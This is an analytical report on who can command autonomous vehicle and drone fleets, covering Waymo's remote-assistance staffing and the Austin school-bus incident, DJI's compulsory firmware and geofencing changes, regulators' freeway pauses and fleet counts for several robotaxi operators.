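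Waymo reserves harder cases for its Event Response Team, senior staff who deal with collisions, police, passengers and towing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal body that investigates accidents, described one such case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a nine-year-old girl, who reported minor injuries. An agent in Novi, Michigan, called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, which was a form of dispatch.

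### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles. In its reply to Markey, Waymo listed operator-to-vehicle ratios among its trade secrets, although the same letter gave both the number of agents and the fleet size. Waymo was presumably protecting more detailed figures, such as the ratio for each city or type of request.

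These numbers are enough to test the common suspicion that people are secretly driving the cars. Waymo's fleet covered more than four million miles a week, which would take about 200,000 hours at a guessed average speed of 20 miles per hour. Seventy agents working around the clock supply 11,760 hours a week, about a seventeenth of the time needed to drive the whole fleet.

It is much harder to infer from the staffing how often cars need advice. If each answer took ten seconds, seventy agents working without pause could answer about 4.2 million requests a week, roughly one for every mile driven. If they were busy a tenth of the time, they would answer about one every ten miles. Waymo told Markey that requests per mile had fallen materially over time, but gave neither a starting figure nor a current one.

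A shared pool works well as long as cars need help at different times. If 1,000 cars sent a request in the same minute, 70 agents giving ten-second answers would need almost two and a half minutes to clear the queue, and longer if only some agents had the right certificate. A surge of requests delayed answers during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025.

The ratio of 43 cars per agent is also out of date. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, put the fleet at around 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October. Without new hires, the ratio would have risen to about 60, but Waymo may well have hired many people. The other six companies' letters contain too little information for even this rough calculation. May Mobility, for instance, mentioned only "a relatively small number" of assistants, all in Ann Arbor, Michigan.

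A California bill proposed requiring one remote assistant or driver for every five passenger vehicles, according to a summary by the California Assembly Transportation Committee. A fleet of 3,000 would need 600 people on duty, more than eight times as many as Waymo had. Such a ratio would make sense for staff who watch vehicles continuously, but if staff only answer occasional questions, limiting how long vehicles wait for a reply would address the danger more directly.

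### Four centres and the accounts inside them

About half of Waymo's agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in two cities in the Philippines. If one centre fails, Waymo's software reassigns its work to the others. If a car loses contact with remote assistance altogether, it can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over.

These arrangements protect against the loss of a centre, but they also increase the harm an intruder could do by capturing one. Agents can take over from a failed centre only if they can answer requests from the cars it normally serves. Each centre could therefore receive requests from much of the fleet, apart from the complex cases that Waymo keeps in the United States.

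On Waymo's account, an intruder who took over a Philippine centre would not come very close to the "driver-like control" that Markey feared. The intruder could send false answers from a few dozen desks, but only to cars that asked for them, and the cars could reject them. The intruder could not open a connection to a chosen car or steer it. Hundreds of false answers could still cause serious problems by leaving cars blocking junctions or breaking traffic laws.

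Waymo also described its defences against stolen accounts. Agents log in on company-managed computers with a password and a physical security device. Each account opens only the tools for which its holder has a certificate, and agents cannot access the system that enforces this limit. Waymo encrypts the connection to its cars, logs every interaction and bans personal electronic devices from the operations floor.

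An outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, examined Waymo's remote assistance programme in 2025, including its cybersecurity, and spent several days at one site. It concluded that Waymo's practices matched the industry's guidance and confirmed that the work was assistance, not remote driving. The audit makes Waymo's account more credible than an unaudited one, but the guidance came from an industry consortium. Aurora told Markey that it had led the consortium's effort to define remote assistance.

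Markey's office was more concerned about driving licences. Waymo's agents in the Philippines hold Philippine licences, pass an English test and train on American road rules, but they do not have to pass an American driving test. The other companies keep all their assistants in the United States. Only Motional reported exceptions to the requirement to hold an American licence, for a few people whose disabilities prevent them from getting one.

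### When a delay of 300 milliseconds matters

The companies' latency figures are hard to compare because they do not all measure the same thing. The companies supplied some of these figures only in follow-up correspondence.

| Company | Time for a message to travel one way |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
| Waymo, centres in the United States | 150 milliseconds (median) |
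| Nuro | 200 milliseconds |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 milliseconds (median) |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds from vehicle to agent, 80 back |
| Zoox | 333 milliseconds at worst |
| Aurora, Tesla | No figure |

Markey's office argued that such differences could make the difference between a safe manoeuvre and a tragedy. It cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledged that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. An extra tenth of a second hardly matters when an agent needs several seconds to understand a scene. Waymo also said that its cars do not depend on agents to avoid collisions.

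Latency matters much more when the remote operator is steering. A car moving at 10 miles per hour travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, enough to hit a pedestrian whom the operator has not yet seen step out. Of the seven companies, only Tesla described remote driving at that speed, and it gave no latency figure.

### From advice to driving at 10 miles per hour

All seven companies let remote staff advise their vehicles. They differ in whether staff can go further.

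| Company | What remote staff can do | Direct control of movement |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | None |
| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice or approve the vehicle's own | None |
| Motional | Approve or suggest a path, or tell the vehicle to move or stop | None |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | None |
| Zoox | Assess a scene or suggest a path | None |
| Waymo | Answer questions or suggest a path | 2 mph, for a stopped car on a fast road |
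| Tesla | Advise, change the path or destination, lock or unlock doors, reboot systems | Up to 10 mph |

Aurora and May Mobility were the most categorical in ruling out remote driving. Aurora wrote that its trucks do not allow remote control of steering, braking or acceleration. May Mobility's assistants have no access to the electronic controls for speed, braking and steering, and the vehicle must approve each of their suggestions before acting on it.

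Waymo also wrote that it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool for moving a stopped car remotely. If a car stops in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained member of the Event Response Team can prompt it to move forward at 2 miles per hour, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training. Waymo does not count this as driving, perhaps because the operator triggers a preset movement instead of holding a virtual steering wheel. But a remote person would still decide that the car should move and roughly where, so the tool is best regarded as a very narrow form of direct movement.

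Tesla's operators have the most control over their cars. They can change a car's destination, nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards, and reboot its systems, though Tesla did not specify which systems or whether the car must be stationary. As a last resort, they can drive it remotely, but the car's driving system must first grant access and then limits the speed to 10 miles per hour. Tesla says this lets an operator move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

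Tesla's letter is slightly inconsistent about when an operator can take control of the car. According to one answer, the car can be moving at up to 2 miles per hour, but according to another, it must be stationary. The difference is small, but it shows how hard it is to establish exact limits from correspondence.

### The school bus in Austin

The companies' main reassurance is that their vehicles will not follow unsafe advice. Zoox, for example, wrote that its robotaxi would ignore guidance that conflicts with reality. Markey's office attributed this claim to every company, which slightly overstates Tesla's position. Tesla described checks on speed, connection quality and the car's condition, but did not explicitly say that the car refuses bad advice.

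An incident in Austin, Texas, tested Waymo's version of the claim. At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed. An agent answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. Another vehicle followed it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, including the Waymo car, and nobody was hurt.

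Markey's office asked whether this agent held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. The NTSB had reported four weeks earlier that the agent was in Novi, Michigan. Distance to the Philippines therefore did not cause the problem, and the case is not evidence against overseas centres.

The Austin case is better evidence of the limits of rejecting advice. A car can reject a suggested path because its sensors detect a cyclist there. In Austin, the car had asked for a fact that it could not establish confidently enough itself, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. The safeguard is probably weakest for the questions on which a car most needs help. Waymo's more careful wording fits this reading, since the company promised that the system is designed to refuse unsafe "path suggestions". In its letter, Waymo also claimed more broadly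 that the car can refuse any guidance it deems unsafe. That may be literally true, but it doesn't protect against unsafe guidance that the car has no way to recognise as unsafe.

The agent's answer may not have been the only cause. Waymo's driving system had a known fault in which cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or folded in its stop arm. The company described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator. Waymo had finished installing a remedy two months before the Austin incident. It is unclear whether the car would have waited if the agent had answered "Yes".

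Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, defended the company's record in January, saying that none of the school-bus incidents had involved a collision and that he was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers (Claims Journal, *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*, 2026). Five other vehicles passed the same bus in Austin, which suggests that human drivers also do poorly around school buses. Testing Peña's claim would require knowing how many stopped buses each group met and how many it passed.

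### Investigations and bills since the replies

The NTSB had not determined a probable cause by September 2026. Phil Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it in 2027 or early 2028. The board also began to examine another incident in Austin, in which a Waymo car passed a school bus on 25 March, and cases of vehicles driving past lowered railway barriers, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

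In November NHTSA opened a formal query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the school-bus incidents it had identified came after the software remedy. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that the regulator would assess the remedy and look for the causes of the later incidents. Those causes could include wrong answers from remote-assistance agents, but the query is limited to school-bus incidents. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

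On 31 March, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he had asked NHTSA for a broader investigation and planned a bill on the location, qualifications and latency of remote operators. Concern about overseas staff was bipartisan. A letter from the Office of Representative Buddy Carter (2026), a Republican, urged the Transportation Department to investigate them because people abroad might influence or even directly control vehicles on American streets. Waymo's reply to Markey, dated one day later, supports the concern about influence but not the one about direct control.

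An earlier Markey bill, the AV Safety Data Act, would make companies report miles travelled and unplanned stoppages (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Those numbers would help show how often cars get stuck, but not how often a person kept one from getting stuck, a figure all seven companies withheld.

Markey did not write to any Chinese companies, so the inquiry contains almost no information about them. They appear only where Waymo contrasted itself with "other U.S. and Chinese companies" that use remote driving. Waymo competes with those companies and gave no staffing figures for them, so its remark cannot be used to compare vehicles per operator.

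### Who can update or halt a whole fleet

All the powers described so far affect one vehicle at a time. The letters contain only scattered hints of control over many vehicles at once. Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are and reduces the number of robotaxis in service when the assistants are overloaded, so a person or program there can withdraw many cars at once. Motional and Nuro design their vehicles to reach a safe state if they lose their connection, so anyone who could cut that connection across a city could stop the cars there without logging in to anything.

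The companies disclosed even less about how they release software. Waymo said only that it tests the rejection of unsafe paths in every release cycle. Three months before it wrote to Markey, it had sent new driving software to 3,067 cars as part of the school-bus recall. Waymo did not say in the letter whose job it was to approve that release, how many approvals it took, or whether someone with one stolen account could have approved it.

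The omission also weakens the firmest assurances in the letters. Aurora wrote that neither its staff nor outsiders can remotely control its trucks on the road. That assurance applies only to the software now on the trucks. Unless separate hardware blocks remote commands, an update could introduce remote driving, remove the 10 mph limit from a Tesla, or make a Waymo car accept every suggestion. A fifteenth question, asking who can send software to every vehicle and how many people have to agree, would have revealed more about concentrated control than asking about the driving licences of the people who answer the cars' requests.

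## Fleet-wide commands that drone makers and vehicle operators have issued

In August 2017 DJI, a Chinese company and the world's leading maker of civilian drones, told owners of its smallest model, the Spark, to install new software by 1 September. It warned that any Spark without the update would not take off after that date. None of the seven companies that answered Senator Markey described a power like this, although several probably have it.

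The table compares the Spark order with five others that covered many machines at once.

| Command | Who gave it | Machines covered | Speed | Command depth | Could owners refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geofencing update, 2015 | DJI | Several drone lines in the US and Europe | Announced in November, began in December | Change limits | DJI called it "mandatory" |
| Spark update, 2017 | DJI | All Sparks | About 11 days' notice | Replace software, or be stopped | Only by giving up flying |
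| End of US no-fly zones, 2025 | DJI | Most of its consumer and enterprise drones in the US | As each owner updated | Change limits (loosened) | Yes |
| School-bus recall, 2025 | Waymo | 3,067 cars | Complete by November | Replace software | Waymo runs the cars itself |
| Freeway pause, 2026 | California's DMV, then Waymo | Cars in five metropolitan areas | Six days at most | Change limits | As above |
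| Flood pause, 2026 | Waymo | Bay Area robotaxis | Same day | Suspend service | As above |

Only the school-bus recall has an exact count. For the others, far fewer machines may have changed their behaviour than the command covered.

### How software and limits reach a DJI drone

A pilot normally flies a DJI drone with a handheld controller and a flight app: DJI Fly for consumers, DJI Pilot 2 for businesses or DJI Agras for farmers. Version 3.0 of DJI's *Drone Security White Paper* describes the controller as a relay that connects to the aircraft by radio and to DJI's servers over the internet. During set-up, a business customer creates an account and activates the drone online, which pairs the drone's serial number with the account.

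Only DJI supplies the drone's built-in software, or firmware. The company signs and encrypts each new version and uploads it to a server, and the owner downloads it through the app. The drone installs it only after verifying the signature. At every start, each layer of software also checks the next one before running it, and start-up fails if any check fails. A hardware mechanism also prevents owners from returning to an older version with known weaknesses.

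These signature checks block malicious software as well as any program the owner might prefer to DJI's. Whoever can get firmware signed has the deepest level of command over the drones that install it. DJI explains how a drone verifies a signature, but not how many employees must approve a release.

DJI drones enforce geofencing without a connection. A signed database on the aircraft lists restricted areas, and the flight-control software compares them with the drone's position from satellite navigation. If the app is online during a flight, it also checks for temporary zones using the location of the phone or controller, blurred to within 5 to 10 kilometres. DJI can therefore add a restriction at short notice for connected drones, but a drone that stays offline enforces only the zones already in its database.

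Business customers can choose how much of this traffic to allow. Pilot 2's Local Data Mode closes the app's connections to the internet.

| What could be sent to the drone | Standard mode | Local Data Mode |
|---|---|---|
| New firmware | Online, if the owner leaves the service on | By memory card, if the owner chooses |
| New geofence data | Online | Nothing new through the app |
| A licence to enter a restricted zone | Online | By memory card, on some models |
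| Routes from DJI's cloud platform | Online, if the owner leaves the service on | None |

A DJI drone that is offline can't receive new commands, but earlier ones stay in effect. It still enforces the flight-restriction zones stored on it and accepts only firmware that DJI has signed.

The cloud platform in the last row, FlightHub 2, lets an organisation plan routes for many drones and dispatch them. A drone flown this way may have a pilot on site with a controller, or it may be kept in a dock, a weatherproof base where it takes off, lands and charges, often in a sparsely populated place. The dock receives its tasks from FlightHub 2, so the platform can dispatch a drone when nobody is there to take over.

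FlightHub 2 divides permissions by role. A "super administrator" has every permission within an organisation, a "device maintainer" manages all its devices, and an ordinary project member can do much less. These roles limit the customer's own staff but not DJI, which runs the service, although the company promises to use customers' data only with permission and to log what its support staff do. Customers who do not want to rely on that promise can run FlightHub 2 on their own servers, according to the summary of version 3.1 of DJI's *Drone Security White Paper*.

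Some drones can also exchange data with their controllers over the 4G phone network, through a DJI server. DJI says this server cannot decrypt the traffic. If that is right, an intruder on the server could cut the connection but could not read or forge the pilot's commands. Firmware still offers deeper access to the aircraft.

### The compulsory Spark update

DJI required a firmware update for all its Spark drones after some fell out of the sky, although it said only a few were affected, Fortune (2017) reported. The update changed how the drone managed its battery, added support for DJI's video goggles and improved a feature for launching the drone from the palm of the hand. DJI described these changes as a single release, so an owner who wanted only the battery fix apparently had to install them all.

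Murison (2017), in *DJI Rolls Out Mandatory Spark Firmware Update*, defended making the update mandatory. He argued that if DJI had found a fault that made its drones fall, it would have been remiss not to recall them or require the fix. A mandatory update also did less damage to the company's image than a recall would have, and it was more convenient for owners, who could update their drones over the internet instead of sending them back to the factory.

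Mortimer (2017), in *DJI Spark owners must update firmware by 1st September 2017*, accepted that the fix made sense but questioned whether DJI should be able to disable other people's property. Critics had earlier told him that DJI would never force an update and could not disable its drones remotely. The Drive's *Update Your DJI Spark Before September 1 or It Won’t Fly Anymore* reported a similar complaint, that DJI kept too much control over products that customers had already bought.

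IBTimes UK noted at the time that DJI did not explain how it would stop a Spark from taking off. The company's announcement is compatible with two methods. The app might have checked the firmware version and refused to start the flight, in which case an owner might have avoided the block by keeping an old version of the app offline. Or the drone's existing firmware might already have contained a way to block take-off after a given date. Going offline would not have helped then, and DJI would have had that power since before the sale.

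The August reports came out before the 1 September deadline, and Mortimer ended his by remarking that owners would have to wait until then to see what would happen. The case shows that DJI was willing to make flight conditional on an update and believed it could enforce the condition, but it does not establish how many Sparks the company grounded.

### From no-fly zones to warnings

DJI introduced geofencing in 2013, when few countries had detailed rules for drones. In November 2015 it announced a broader version. Fortune (2015) reported that a "mandatory" update would reach DJI's Phantom, Inspire and Matrice drones in the United States and Europe from December. The company was also working with an airspace-data firm to include temporary flight restrictions, such as those around stadiums during events.

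Hunterbrook's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* describes how DJI enforced its no-fly zones. A drone inside a zone could not take off, and one that reached the edge from outside slowed down and hovered. If a drone got in anyway, it landed automatically, and the pilot could move it sideways but could not stop the descent. DJI could impose these limits with a database entry, without steering individual drones.

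In effect, DJI could veto flights that a government had already approved, because pilots with official permission still needed the company's permission too. Before the zones changed, Switzerland's Federal Office of Civil Aviation (FOCA) told these pilots to request an unlock from DJI and send proof of their permit, because the office could not help. DJI later admitted that American pilots could get instant approval from an automated government system and then have to wait for a DJI employee to review the same flight. The company considered this delay especially unacceptable for public-safety agencies.

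On 13 January 2025, DJI gave up most of its power to block drone flights in the United States. It replaced its own map with data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and turned restricted zones into "enhanced warning zones", where the app alerts the pilot but does not prevent the flight. DJI said owners had to connect the app to the internet and click "Update" to receive the change. Owners could keep the old zones by not updating, which makes this the most voluntary of the recorded commands.

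DJI denied any political motive. It said that aviation regulators hold the pilot responsible, and that it had made the same change in parts of Europe a year earlier with no evidence of increased risk. An FAA spokesperson confirmed that the agency does not require manufacturers to provide geofencing, according to PetaPixel's *DJI Gets Rid of No-Fly Zones, Users Expected to Fly Safely* (2025). DJI also wrote that its system had always been an educational tool and never a means of enforcement, which is hard to accept because the software could force a drone to land.

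Critics worried most about drones weighing less than 250 grams. Pilots can switch off the radio identification on these models, so the geofence had been one of the few remaining safeguards. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* connected this worry with a collision in which a small DJI drone damaged the wing of an aircraft fighting the Los Angeles wildfires. The collision happened the week before the new policy, so the policy cannot have caused it, and the old system had evidently not kept every drone out of dangerous airspace.

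The company extended the change to its remaining markets from 17 November 2025. Agricultural drones needed new firmware, which began to arrive in December, and DJI (2025) planned to close its unlocking service in early 2026. After that, an owner who never installed the update might have a drone that still enforces the old zones, with no way to request an exception.

DJI's removal of the barriers around American airports and prisons expanded what machines could do more clearly than any other recorded command. It took one policy change, which no regulator had to approve. Pilots still decided where to fly. Because the warning system remains, DJI could presumably restore the barriers on most models with another data update, at least on drones whose owners accepted it.

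### Audits of DJI and the American restrictions

The American security firm OnDefend tested two DJI models, the Air 3S and the Matrice 4E, between October 2025 and March 2026. DJI authorised the work, but the testers bought the consumer drones without telling the company and took the others from a dealer's stock. OnDefend's *DJI Security Assessment* (2026) reports ten low-risk findings and nothing more serious. The testers found no evidence of backdoors, no data leaving the United States and no viable way to hijack the drones. They tried and failed to modify the controllers' firmware and to replay, jam or inject commands on the main radio link.

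DJI promises in its white paper that an app in Local Data Mode, its offline mode, will make no network requests. OnDefend confirmed that flight data stayed on the device, but found that the controller's operating system and other apps could still connect to the network. It advised anyone who wants complete isolation to disconnect the controller as well.

sUAS News' *Inside the DJI Trust Center* (2026), a review by a security tester, is much more sceptical. It points out that DJI's *Security Audits & Certifications* pads its list with three certificates for a robot vacuum cleaner, and that testers have repeatedly let DJI fix faults before publication. In a 2020 audit by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, a drone from DJI's locked-down "Government Edition" reached the company's commercial servers and downloaded ordinary firmware over the internet. DJI supplied an update during the audit,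 and the final report no longer counted this as a vulnerability. For anyone relying on a special offline edition, it is probably the most instructive finding on the list.

The review goes too far in arguing that OnDefend's test disproved an old promise that the Government Edition could never share data. OnDefend tested ordinary models several years after that promise, and the traffic it detected did not include flight data. But the review is right in its main criticism that each audit covers one product and one version for a limited time. OnDefend makes the same point about its own work and recommends full tests of every new firmware version.

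According to DJI's newer white paper, which the review cites, FlightHub 2 had no multi-factor authentication until the third quarter of 2025. Until then, a stolen password may have been enough to log in to an account that could dispatch docked drones.

The scope of OnDefend's assessment included drones, controllers, apps, circuit boards and radio signals, but did not list DJI's update servers or signing process. This is the assessment's larger gap on the question of centralized control, because a drone installs whatever update DJI signs. DJI could therefore change how even a perfectly secure drone behaves through an official update, without a hidden backdoor. An update released next month could behave differently from the one OnDefend tested.

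DJI could also once change its flight app on an owner's phone with less outside checking than the Google Play store normally provides. River Loop Security's *Security Questions Regarding the Recent DJI Go 4 App* (2021) found that DJI GO 4, the app through which Spark owners had received their update, could update itself in a way that avoided some of the store's controls.

The American government has responded by restricting sales of new models. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve radio equipment, put DJI on its Covered List of suppliers it regards as a security risk, so new DJI models can no longer get that approval. DJI has appealed, arguing that the government identified no specific, documented vulnerability. The government was supposed to carry out a security review but had not begun it by its December deadline, according to Digital Camera World's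 *The US never conducted its promised security review of DJI*. DJI published OnDefend's results in May 2026, and they became part of the argument at the FCC, where more than 3,000 Americans had asked for access to DJI drones.

The absence of a documented flaw is relevant to the fear that DJI's products are badly made, but much less relevant to the fear that a Chinese company, or a government with power over it, could send a harmful update through the normal channel. Refusing to approve new models does not address that second fear for the drones Americans already own, which still accept firmware signed by DJI. A rule on who may sign updates, or an independent check before release, would address the risk from existing drones more directly.

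### Waymo's recalls and its retreat from the freeways

Waymo operates its own driverless cars, so no separate owner could decline the new software in its 2025 recall over school buses. A recall is a legal declaration that a vehicle has a safety defect, and fixing a driverless car may not require a workshop visit.

A second problem emerged in spring 2026, when Waymo's cars drove into closed construction areas on freeways. The company paused freeway rides in May and filed a recall report in June describing more than a dozen such incidents. The recall covered nearly 4,000 robotaxis (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Waymo resumed freeway service later in the year.

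On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway-patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. California's DMV changed Waymo's permit on 11 November. The order barred the company from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any freeway in the state, according to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026). The DMV concluded that the incursions had continued despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective steps after similar incidents in May, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026).

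That report's headline is misleading, because the DMV has no authority outside California. Waymo voluntarily extended the pause to its other markets while it evaluated its cars' performance. The pause changed service only where Waymo offered freeway rides. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) counted 13 operating areas and *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) counted 15, but both listed the same five with freeway service: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

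Waymo itself therefore made the decision for three of those five. The DMV's order and Waymo's wider pause both became public on 17 November, so at most six days separated them. The cars may have responded much faster. Waymo's fleet of perhaps 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles includes cars in cities without freeway service, so fewer than that lost access to roads they had been using. The restriction was also modest, since cars kept carrying passengers on ordinary streets and Waymo continued to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

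Potter reported that to get the restriction lifted, Waymo has to prove that its cars reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV gave no timetable. Central control made it easy to take every car off the freeway, but not to repair the fault. A fleet-wide update also leaves any fault it misses in every car, and school-bus incidents continued after Waymo had updated all the affected cars.

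The following day, 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets in the Bay Area. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, and it suspended service at about 11 a.m. One car had blocked traffic at a flooded San Francisco junction and another was disabled elsewhere in the city, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Service was still suspended four hours later. Such a command can keep more cars out of the water, but it cannot move one that has already broken down.

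California's two-minute rule for clearing driverless vehicles from an emergency area would require manufacturers to issue a more demanding command, and to do so much faster. They would have two minutes to send the instruction, but the deadline does not cover how long the cars take to leave. At 20 miles per hour a car travels about two-thirds of a mile in two minutes, and in a jam around a fire it might barely move. The rule shows what the state expects of fleet platforms, but a log from a real closure would be better evidence that they can do it.

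### Weighing safety against control

These commands can considerably improve safety. Suppose that 50,000 drones share a battery fault and 60 per cent of their owners install a voluntary fix. The other 20,000 drones would keep flying over people who had no say. A compulsory update protects those people and takes each owner perhaps half an hour. The case for compulsory updates is stronger still for driverless cars, because passengers cannot inspect the software and leaving a known fault in some cars would have no obvious benefit.

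A maker that can ground a drone over its battery can also ground it over an unpaid bill or a political dispute. The Spark's owners had to trust DJI's judgement about the fault, the deadline and the contents of the update. One way to keep most of the safety benefit with less trust in the maker would be for drones to require a second signature from an aviation regulator before accepting a grounding order. This would delay urgent groundings, and it would work only if the maker could not remove the requirement with an update.

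Most of the recorded commands restricted or suspended machines, or threatened to. None sent a large number of machines to a place the issuer had chosen. This pattern partly reflects what gets reported. Every robotaxi trip begins with a central instruction to go somewhere, but nobody reports it because it concerns one car and a passenger who asked for it, whereas a pause across five metropolitan areas makes the news. The record is therefore strong evidence that companies stop and limit whole fleets, but only weak evidence that they rarely direct many machines at once.

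The Spark update and the school-bus recall matter, despite their harmless contents, because in both a company replaced or set out to replace the software on a whole class of machines, the deepest level of command. The drones checked that DJI had signed the package, and a signed package containing something other than a battery fix would have passed the same check.

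## Counting the machines under each controller

For most fleets, the only available count is a total that a company, regulator or outside tracker compiled for another purpose. It may include machines that would not receive a command sent from the platform.

| Fleet | Date | Machines | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon warehouse robots | Mid-2025 | Over 1,000,000 | Deployed |
| Waymo | October 2026 | 4,000 to 4,471 | In service (estimates) |
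| Pony.ai | 30 September 2026 | 2,768 | In the company's reported fleet |
| WeRide | 31 July 2026 | Over 1,800 | In the company's reported fleet |
| Tesla robotaxis in Texas | 17 November 2026 | 1,507 | Registered |
| Apollo Go (Baidu) | Third quarter of 2026 | Perhaps 1,200 | In service (inferred from mileage) |
| DJI drones | – | Unknown | Sold |
| Delivery and cleaning robots, all makers | – | Unknown | Sold or rented |

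None of these figures counts connected machines, although a fleet-wide command depends on that number more than on any other.

### Deployed, registered and in service

Amazon's figure is the largest and one of the vaguest. Quartz's *Amazon now has 1 million robots* reported that the millionth robot went to Japan and that the company had more than 300 facilities worldwide. Amazon still gives "more than one million robots" on an undated page about its fulfilment network. According to GeekWire, the company had "deployed its 1 millionth robot", which could count only the robots now at work or also include retired ones, and some of its early Kiva robots have probably worn out.

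Sales totals are a worse measure of how many machines a company can control, because they include machines that no longer work or are offline. Suppose a maker sells 10,000 cleaning robots a year for ten years and each lasts four years. It can truthfully advertise 100,000 robots sold, but only 40,000 still work. If 70 per cent of those are online on a given day, an update sent that day reaches 28,000. Even an exact sales figure for DJI would therefore be a poor guide to how many drones the company can command.

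Texas has the best public records of robotaxi numbers. Since 28 May 2026, companies that run driverless vehicles commercially there have needed a state authorisation, and each company adds and removes vehicles on its own list, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026) reported that the first lists showed 577 vehicles for Waymo and 42 for Tesla. By 1 September, Waymo had 736 and Tesla had 314, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Texas registry*. On 17 November, Tesla added 201 vehicles in one batch and overtook Waymo; Tesla then had 1,507 vehicles and Waymo had 1,321, according to *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

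A registered car may not be in service. *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles* (Lambert, 2026) reports that eight Tesla robotaxis were active in Austin over a week in September, when the company had more than 300 on its statewide list. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reports a smaller gap two months later. Riders had logged 518 of the 1,107 Cybercabs (Tesla's two-seat robotaxi) registered by 26 November. Riders miss some cars, so 518 is a minimum.

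The right count depends on the command. A dispatcher can assign passengers only to cars in service, but a parked Cybercab with a working connection can still install software. The Texas list may also undercount the cars that can receive an update from Tesla, because TxDMV does not require authorisation for individually owned cars in personal use, and Tesla sends software to cars it has sold as well. The register does not show whether the same people approve releases for both the authorised cars and the privately owned ones.

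Baidu publishes mileage but not a current fleet total for Apollo Go, its robotaxi service. 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, reports that the service drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter of 2026, or some 370,000 a day. In February Waymo's 3,000 cars were covering more than four million miles a week, about 306 kilometres per car per day. If Apollo Go's cars averaged the same daily distance, it would take about 1,200 of them to cover its reported mileage.

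The true fleet could easily be larger, because idle cars add nothing to the mileage but may still accept commands. Apollo Go stopped taking paid orders across Wuhan after many of its cars halted there in late March, and although service later returned to some areas, Apollo Go was still testing on Wuhan's roads in November to prepare for a wider restart, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026).

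### Owner, commander and cloud host

Fleet totals usually appear under one company's name, but up to three kinds of company can be involved. The owner holds legal title to the machine and can sell it or leave it switched off. The commander runs a control point whose orders the machine accepts, and a fleet can have one commander for dispatch and another for software. The cloud host runs the computers that the fleet platform depends on.

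| Fleet | Owner | Commander | Cloud host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Amazon | Amazon, at each site or above it | Probably Amazon, at least in part |
| Waymo | Waymo | Waymo, with Uber handling bookings in two cities | Unclear |
| Tesla robotaxis | Tesla | Tesla | Unclear |
| Pony.ai | Pony.ai or a partner | Partner for operations, Pony.ai probably for software | Unclear |
| Apollo Go | Baidu, possibly with partners | Baidu | Probably Baidu, which sells cloud services |
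| DJI drones | Customers | Pilots for flights, DJI for firmware | DJI, or the customer's own servers |

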